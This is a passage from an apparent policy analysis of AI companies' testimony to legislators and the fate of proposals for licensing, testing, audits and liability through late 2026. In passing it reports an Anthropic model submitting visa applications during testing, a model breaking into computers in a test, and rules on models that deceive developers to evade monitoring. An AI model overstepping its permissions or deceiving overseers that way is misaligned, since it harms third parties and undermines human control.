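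Leach also found that senators repeated witnesses' claims without the caveats. In May 2023 Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Her other example is weaker, because Durbin did hedge, referring to AI's "potential" and what drug companies "could" do with it.

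The pattern also appears outside her sample, and in claims about danger as well as benefits. Stevens overstated how reliably Claude refused dangerous requests, and Ogles and Magaziner described an international hacking campaign as an attack on the United States. Each time, the member's version was simpler and more dramatic than the company's, and the witness did not correct it, so a company can benefit from an exaggeration that someone else makes.

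Leach is less convincing on where the ideas came from. She quotes Dally's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle and says Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker used it in May and Dally in September, so Booker cannot have got it from him. Coons also raised Chinese values in AI four months before Dally testified. Leach attributes a quotation from Dally about preserving the American lead to the May hearing, which he did not attend. Coons may have been responding to Altman, who had called US leadership critical that morning, but senators had worried about China long before they met him. The largest estimate of AI's benefits in her paper, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who testified to warn about the technology.

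Senators proposed limits on AI even when they believed it was inevitable. Booker made his remark about the genie while arguing for a new agency. In May, Hawley asked all three witnesses whether companies should pause development for six months, as an open letter signed by Marcus and thousands of others had proposed. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal also thought a pause would not happen, and Leach infers that he had given up on laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI. But six weeks after Blumenthal said a pause would not happen, he and Hawley published a plan to require developers to get licences.

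She has a better point about Altman's account of the choices. He contrasted releasing models gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but left out the option of not building it.

Leach appears to have coded the hearings alone, so her study doesn't show whether another reader would have found the same themes. She studied one subcommittee and had no comparison group, such as hearings without company witnesses. She also starts from the view, which many AI researchers reject, that AI models only copy existing work and that companies exaggerate their value. Her quotations remain useful because readers can check them against the transcripts. They show that senators and companies shared certain ideas, but not that the senators got those ideas from the companies.

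### Research on regulatory capture

Hearings are only one way to influence policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Most were with people at universities, research organisations and think tanks, and the interviewees also included a current and a former congressional staff member. The researchers count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company can profit from a rule without regulatory capture.

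The researchers showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Control over what information policymakers receive | 9 |
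| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Several of these channels are visible in the hearings. Booker called Altman a unicorn and Fetterman called meeting him a highlight, which suggests that status helped. Altman promised to send Kennedy a list of tests, but what followed was a document OpenAI had already published. This shows how a company can control information without refusing a request. The former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that, at one hearing, experts from a cryptocurrency exchange offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Much of Anthropic's testimony also fits that description.

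Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors. On this view, Altman's 2025 position was typical of technology companies, unlike his 2023 licensing plan.

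Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, fears that rules written for a particular technology will protect big companies. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather all the knowledge they need, so the best organised firms end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He would mostly leave AI to the courts and to existing law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. Hawley shared Dickinson's distrust of agencies but wanted Congress to create a new right to sue.

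Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, but in early 2024 there was very little AI regulation to capture. The interviews recorded the experts' beliefs and do not show what changed legislators' minds. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and such employees might have described the same meetings differently.

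Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 written comments to US federal agencies on possible AI rules and related questions. They found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, as one theory of capture holds. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

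The finding about citations fits the way companies testified, although a citation count doesn't measure quality and a company may know something important that nobody has published. Amodei asked senators to rely on a study they could not read, and Graham asked legislators to rely on an investigation by his own employer. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority. A legislator can do little to test a claim that rests on authority except ask for the underlying data, in private if necessary.

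Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view. They searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted their list of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation, which Altman and Smith also made to Cruz, was among the most common. The count shows how widespread such arguments were in the news, but not whether they persuaded anyone. The claim about innovation can also be correct, since some regulation does slow it.

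### Positions and business models

Witnesses tended to recommend policies that suited their companies' businesses. Meta and Stability AI published models and defended openness, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept theirs closed and stressed the dangers of release. Nvidia, which sold chips, opposed strict export controls, while Anthropic, which bought computing power and did not offer Claude in China, supported them. IBM and Aleph Alpha wanted rules on how AI was used, which would put much of the burden on their customers. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences when few companies could match GPT-4, and opposed mandatory approval before release once several could.

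It is easy to read too much into a witness's apparent self-interest, because almost any position looks self-interested to someone looking for a motive. Altman supported licences in 2023, so critics could say that he wanted to keep out competitors. If he had opposed them, critics would have said that he wanted to avoid regulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses, but in 2025 OpenAI's Altman told Cruz that one light federal approach sounded great, while Anthropic's Clark told the House that states should keep the option to act if there was no federal framework. Google DeepMind had closed models and a wealthy parent company, but Ghahramani did not ask the Lords for the licences that Microsoft's Larter wanted. Companies with different businesses sometimes agreed. Larter and Meta's Sherman both accepted that developers should withhold certain models. A company's business therefore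 makes some positions much more likely than others, but its leaders' beliefs and their judgement of what a government will accept can also influence its testimony.

### Statements against interest

Courts and historians often give extra weight to a statement that hurts the person who makes it, and some company witnesses made such statements. Amodei said compulsory testing might substantially slow AI development, which would have included Anthropic's. Clark wrote that DeepSeek's R1 did not create materially new national security risks, although a more alarming answer would have strengthened his case for chip controls. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned the Lords to be sceptical of evidence from industry, including her own.

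An action that seems to go against a company's interests can still benefit it. Anthropic's disclosure of the cyberattack embarrassed the company, but it also advertised how capable Claude was and won praise from the committee.

By 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had all backed away from the binding rules they had supported in 2023. Each could give a reason, but they did so as the models grew more powerful and the proposed rules would have begun to matter. Legislators should probably discount a company's promise to accept a rule that is still years away.

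Admissions about what a company is already doing deserve more weight. Sinclair, Carter and Claybaugh all made such admissions about training data, and none of these answers helped their own side.

### Whether companies steered the legislators

Some of the legislators' proposals resembled what the companies had asked for, as they would if the companies had steered the legislators. Blumenthal said he could trace parts of his framework to Altman's comments, and the ban on state AI laws that House Republicans proposed in May 2025 matched part of what the companies had just endorsed. Senators had also met Altman privately before he testified, so his influence was probably greater than the public record shows.

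Legislators often used companies' information and then chose their own remedy. Hawley proposed letting people sue AI companies before hearing Altman's views on the idea. He and Blumenthal then included a right to sue in their framework despite the companies' objections, and made licensing broader than Altman had wanted. The Lords heard Larter's case for licences but didn't adopt it, and they warned the government about regulatory capture after taking evidence from the companies most likely to benefit from it. Committees in London and Canberra rejected most of what the companies wanted on copyright.

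Blumenthal often quoted witnesses, but that is weak evidence that he followed their advice. Tran and colleagues describe a similar problem with federal agencies, citing a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of an agency's references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials often mention a comment to show that they considered it before rejecting it.

Legislators also influenced witnesses. A committee chair chooses the subject and the panel, and companies know what the chair wants to hear. Blumenthal wanted rules in 2023, and Altman and Smith proposed licences. Cruz wanted as few rules as possible in 2025, and the same two men told him that requiring approval before release would be harmful. In these two hearings, the witnesses' advice followed the chairs' opinions at least as closely as the chairs' opinions followed the advice.

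Companies probably had more influence over what legislators believed about the technology, though even this was limited at first. Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Hawley said he was worried about lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He did not mention biological weapons or models that copy themselves, which Altman had brought up. By 2025 Hawley was sponsoring a bill to test models for loss of control and use by hostile governments. Amodei had helped bring such dangers to his attention, but so had Bengio and Russell, neither of whom was selling an AI model.

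## What became of the proposals in law and policy

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on any of the five main ideas from the hearings: licensing, pre-release testing, independent audits, a public body to measure AI risks, and liability for harm. Two presidents and three states had acted on some of them, usually in a milder form than the witnesses had proposed.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | What took effect | What failed or ended | Pending in Congress |
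|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Altman and Smith in 2023, Marcus, Bengio, Russell | No licensing law, though critics say federal pressure since June 2026 works like one | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework | MONITOR Act |
| Pre-release testing | Altman, Amodei | Voluntary agreements with government testers | The 2023 executive order, which made developers report test results | SAFE AI draft; the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
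| Independent audits | Altman, Amodei | An Illinois law, with audits from 2028; a voluntary pledge by six companies | California's SB 1047 | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts |
| A public body to measure risks | Amodei and Clark; Altman and Marcus wanted an agency with wider powers | The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which no statute protects | Cantwell's bill to give the institute a basis in law | All three 2026 bills |
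| Liability | Hawley and Blumenthal, while companies wanted limits | No federal AI liability law | Hawley's bill on Section 230 | SAFE AI draft; AI LEAD Act |

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed the first binding federal rules for frontier models on 30 October 2023, five and a half months after Altman's first hearing. His executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies training such a model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department what they were doing, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

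Under the order, a developer could still release a model whatever the tests showed. This made the order much closer to the registration Altman had mentioned in his written statement than to the licence he had described to Kennedy. It was also weaker than Amodei's plan, which would have required a model to pass tests before release.

The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day, as the Republican platform had promised. By outside estimates, Musk's company xAI released the first model above the main threshold, Grok 3, a month later. The order was probably most useful as a source of information about models still in training, and the public never saw that information.

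### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

Amodei's request for better measurement came closest to adoption. He had asked Congress to fund NIST, and on 1 November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year, much less than the budget of its British counterpart.

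The institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the change in the same week that senators were rewriting the ban on state AI laws. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He still wanted the centre to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so it kept the part of its work that Amodei had considered most urgent. He also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, even though it is supposed to find faults in that technology.

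CAISI's legal position is weak. Lutnick created it within his department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. Clark had asked the House to make it permanent in June 2025. A year later, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have done so and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is about ten times what Congress allowed the institute in 2024. The centre would have written voluntary standards but would not have decided which models companies could release.

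Funding matters because the quality of testing depends on the people who do it. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026 that relied on CAISI to assess models. Commenting on the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questioned OpenAI's assumption that private assessors should do much of the work. It argued that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there were about five frontier laboratories to cover.

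### Early access and the argument about a hidden licence

In its first year, the second Trump administration mostly treated AI safety rules as an obstacle. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterward, most noticeably among administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI.

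On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare reported that October that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

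The Center for American Progress also argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. It notes that experts across the political spectrum have described the system this way.

They are right about the government's power. A company that has watched a competitor withdraw its products will hesitate to release a model that officials dislike, even if the law allows it. But under a licensing system of the kind Altman proposed in 2023, an applicant would also know which tests a model has to pass. Under the 2026 arrangement, a company can't look up what it has to prove, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials hold back a model because it is dangerous or because its developer is out of favour. Altman and Smith had warned Cruz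 in 2025 about requiring approval before release. A year later their industry faced something similar, under rules that were probably less predictable than those in a statute would have been.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed the strictest of the early state bills, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill's successor, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models' risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to third-party auditing before release. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

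OpenAI opposed the California bill 15 months after Altman had asked the Senate for tests, independent audits and a federal agency. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, which was consistent with Altman's testimony. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only audit requirement on offer. After California lawmakers accepted some of its amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

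Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of where people used them, which could give a false sense of security about small, specialised systems. Montgomery had similarly urged the Senate to regulate uses of AI.

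Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, then wrote a milder one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 drops the audits, the state board and the ban on dangerous releases. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and cannot punish employees who report catastrophic dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The law took effect in January 2026.

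New York's RAISE Act was weakened in the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, a small penalty for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

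Both laws mainly require companies to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach and contrasts it with 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing. Such a law has some value even if it changes nothing at first, because a company can no longer quietly drop its framework when a competitor catches up. However, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

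Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 and its governor signed in July. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* contrasted the vote with a year in which opponents of regulation did everything they could to keep the federal government from governing AI. The audits start in 2028, five years after Altman recommended them, so nobody yet knows how much access the auditors will get or what will happen to a company that does badly.

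### External auditors by the end of 2026

The Trump administration got an earlier but weaker commitment in September 2026, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety. The accord contained four promises but gave no dates for meeting them. Microsoft, whose president had called for AI licensing in Senate testimony in 2023, did not sign.

A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then began to supervise the companies. It first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

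On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

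The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check, and the companies will write those standards themselves. A company could keep every pledge and still learn very little about whether its models are safe.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, warned that voluntary transparency would reveal only what the companies allowed. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards written by the government.

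### Liability

Hawley asked why Congress didn't "just let people sue you," but his question has had little effect on federal law. In September 2025 he and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones, but Congress has not passed it. The California and New York safety laws also do little for injured people, because they leave enforcement to the state and create no new right for individuals to sue.

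At the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that people might already be able to sue AI companies, and he was partly right. Families have sued under existing law over deaths they blame on chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of one such case, against Character.AI, to go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

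These cases each involve a single person and a product the company had sold to the public. They offer less guidance on a model that breaks into a stranger's computers during a test. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI accepted liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI stated this as a single principle and left others to turn it into a workable standard. Altman's written answer to Durbin three years earlier was about as general.

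### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, two from each party. It was a narrower version of their June draft, which they had reworked over seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that as fast for Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It was still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its status.

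The bill's coverage depends on training compute and spending. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial later modification. The heavier duties depend on how much a developer and its affiliates have spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. State laws use revenue, which misses a laboratory that has spent billions on a model but has not yet sold anything, so spending is a better measure in that case. The spending test also addresses the worry about small firms that Altman raised in 2023, and Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promotes the bill partly on the ground that it spares smaller innovators.

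The definition of an incident can matter just as much. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, so companies would have had to report some near misses. But the state laws include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the draft left these out. An early sign of the "sleeper agents" Clark had discussed with Dunn might well be deception that causes no damage.

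By December Trahan had revised the bill and two stronger proposals had joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer has to show:

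| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Evaluation | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
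| Closest testimony | Altman on audits | Altman and Smith on licences in 2023 | Amodei on compulsory tests in 2023 |

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, he called its rules "commonsense regulations". The bill would revive the licensing idea that Altman had abandoned. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, which may make it easier to defend than it would have been in 2025.

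The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would require tests before a company used a model internally and before it sold one, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research. No company witness described in the earlier sections asked for anything like this. Most measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait, although the secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

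The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress but will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025 is also pending. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that its tests would have to match or exceed the methods real attackers were likely to use, and that the Energy Department would use the results to help develop licensing procedures. The two senators thus still supported licensing but put testing first, which is sensible when nobody can yet say what tests a model should have to pass to get a licence.

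### The companies ask again, September 2026

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies publicly called for regulation. Their warnings met "political intransigence in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, played down his own role and told CNN that he preferred a "partnership" with the companies.

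The companies agreed less than they seemed to, so senators had no single industry position to follow. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that these talks would let the industry police itself.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators negotiating a bill might introduce it the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which Solender (2026) described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* as a rare moment of agreement between the parties. By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall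 out in Senate* that senators could introduce anything before the November election.

Preemption of state law was one obstacle. The advocacy groups' letter asked Congress to let states go beyond federal rules, and in June Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, had called overriding state law a "non-starter". Cantwell set out her own aims, though not a bill, in October, when the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) listed six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms.

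Lawmakers made new demands in late November in response to reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models could not be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asking for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now". Schatz, who had asked Altman in 2025 whether self-regulation was enough, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until the following year.

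In 2023, Durbin expressed amazement that companies were pleading for regulation. In 2026 they were pleading again, and Congress still had not acted. This is evidence against the idea that Congress does whatever the AI industry wants. Companies can block a bill more easily than they can get one passed, because a few important people can stop one by objecting to it.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

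In Canada, companies testified about an actual bill, while the US hearings of 2023 mostly concerned laws that nobody had written. The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, created a commissioner to help enforce the rules, and allowed fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue for the worst offences. But it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations.

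The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments in late 2023. The amendments listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and the moderation and ranking of online content, and added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. In February 2024, witnesses from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified to the House of Commons industry committee. They generally supported some regulation but asked members to narrow the bill, and objected, among other things, to its broad treatment of content ranking. Bengio also testified and urged Parliament to pass a law quickly.

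Such requests are much easier to judge than Altman's request for an agency. A legislator can compare a company's amendment with the original clause and ask which of the company's products the change would exempt. Researchers can later compare the amendment with the final text. Witnesses testifying on a bill also have to take positions on its details.

However, there was no final text to compare. The committee spent most of its detailed work on the privacy part of C-27 and stalled. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the suspension of Parliament, which killed the bill. The new government elected that April did not revive it. The companies had wanted a weaker law, but their testimony does little to explain why none passed. The bill had many other critics, who complained that the government had consulted too few people outside industry, and Trudeau's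 political troubles had little to do with AI.

### How to tell whether testimony caused a policy

A policy that resembles a witness's proposal may have come from somewhere else. Four kinds of evidence help to settle the matter.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check. The policy must come after the testimony, and the case for influence is stronger if the policy's drafters were not already working on the idea before then. Timing can rule out some claims of influence but can't establish any, since a great deal of AI policy came after the 2023 hearings.

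A similarity between testimony and a law is better evidence of influence when it is unusual. Dozens of people were asking for safety tests in 2023, so a law that requires tests doesn't show that a particular witness influenced it. An odd definition or a specific number that appears first in one company's testimony and then in a statute would be much better evidence.

Legislators sometimes say where they got an idea. Blumenthal credited witnesses with parts of his framework, although it never became law. In 2026 Rep. Whitesides's office announced a bill to monitor AI that improves itself, and said the bill "responds directly" to a public statement in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, though the employees had not testified. Legislators also have reasons to credit a respectable source for something they already wanted to do.

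Finally, policy changes had possible causes other than testimony, many of them in 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a House bill to let the government shut down risky models followed what its sponsors considered an unprecedented cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. The Mythos announcement changed the administration's policy within weeks, after two years of hearings had not. The 2024 election led to the end of Biden's order. Companies and investors also spend heavily on politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

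Legislators who have heard testimony warning of a danger may react faster when an incident occurs, and will have a remedy ready. Amodei and Graham had both told Congress about dangerous abilities before Mythos appeared. But this influence is hard to detect, because the legislators' response would look the same if the incident alone had alarmed them.

### Applying the test to the compute threshold

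The threshold in Biden's order is a good test case because Altman had recommended a threshold to Ossoff under oath, and because people can trace a number from one text to the next.

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 and the order came out on 30 October, so his testimony could have influenced it. However, he and Amodei had already met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May, together with the heads of Google and Microsoft. The officials who would write the order could question the companies directly and did not need a Senate transcript to learn about thresholds.

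The order combined the two approaches that Altman had discussed with Ossoff, computation and capabilities. It described the models it covered by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. It then used 10²⁶ operations as a working threshold until the Commerce Department could set a better one. The lower threshold for biological models also covered some of the small, specialised models that Smith had warned Ossoff about seven weeks earlier.

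But Altman never gave a number for the threshold, and he wanted it to trigger a licence, while the order required only reports. His first example of a dangerous ability, persuading and manipulating people, is not on the order's main list. The list is closer to Amodei's testimony in July, though biosecurity specialists had been warning the government about the same dangers for some time.

A more likely source for the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a paper published on 6 July 2023 by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, several of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives the same figure as an example of how a law might define the models it covers. But 10²⁶ is also a round number somewhat above the computation used to train the largest models of the time, so officials who wanted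 to exempt existing models could have chosen it independently.

The executive order mentions neither Altman nor any congressional hearing. This is weak evidence that his testimony did not influence the order, because executive orders seldom cite the sources of their details.

The main alternative explanations are therefore the research paper, the private meetings and the administration's own experience. In October 2022 the administration had restricted exports of advanced chips based partly on their computing performance, so officials were used to regulating AI through hardware. Several of these explanations also involve AI companies, and OpenAI may well have influenced the threshold through its researchers or its access to the White House even if Altman's testimony made no difference.

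The evidence suggests that the order would probably have contained a compute threshold even if Altman had never testified. His answer to Ossoff may have made the idea more familiar and respectable, but there is no sign that it did more. Early drafts of the order, or interviews with the people who wrote it, could change this conclusion.

The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations stayed in use after the order ended. It appears in SB 1047 (2024), SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*. Their drafters most likely copied the figure from the order or from one another. The number has not changed, although developers have since become far more efficient and Altman had advised Congress to keep adjusting it.
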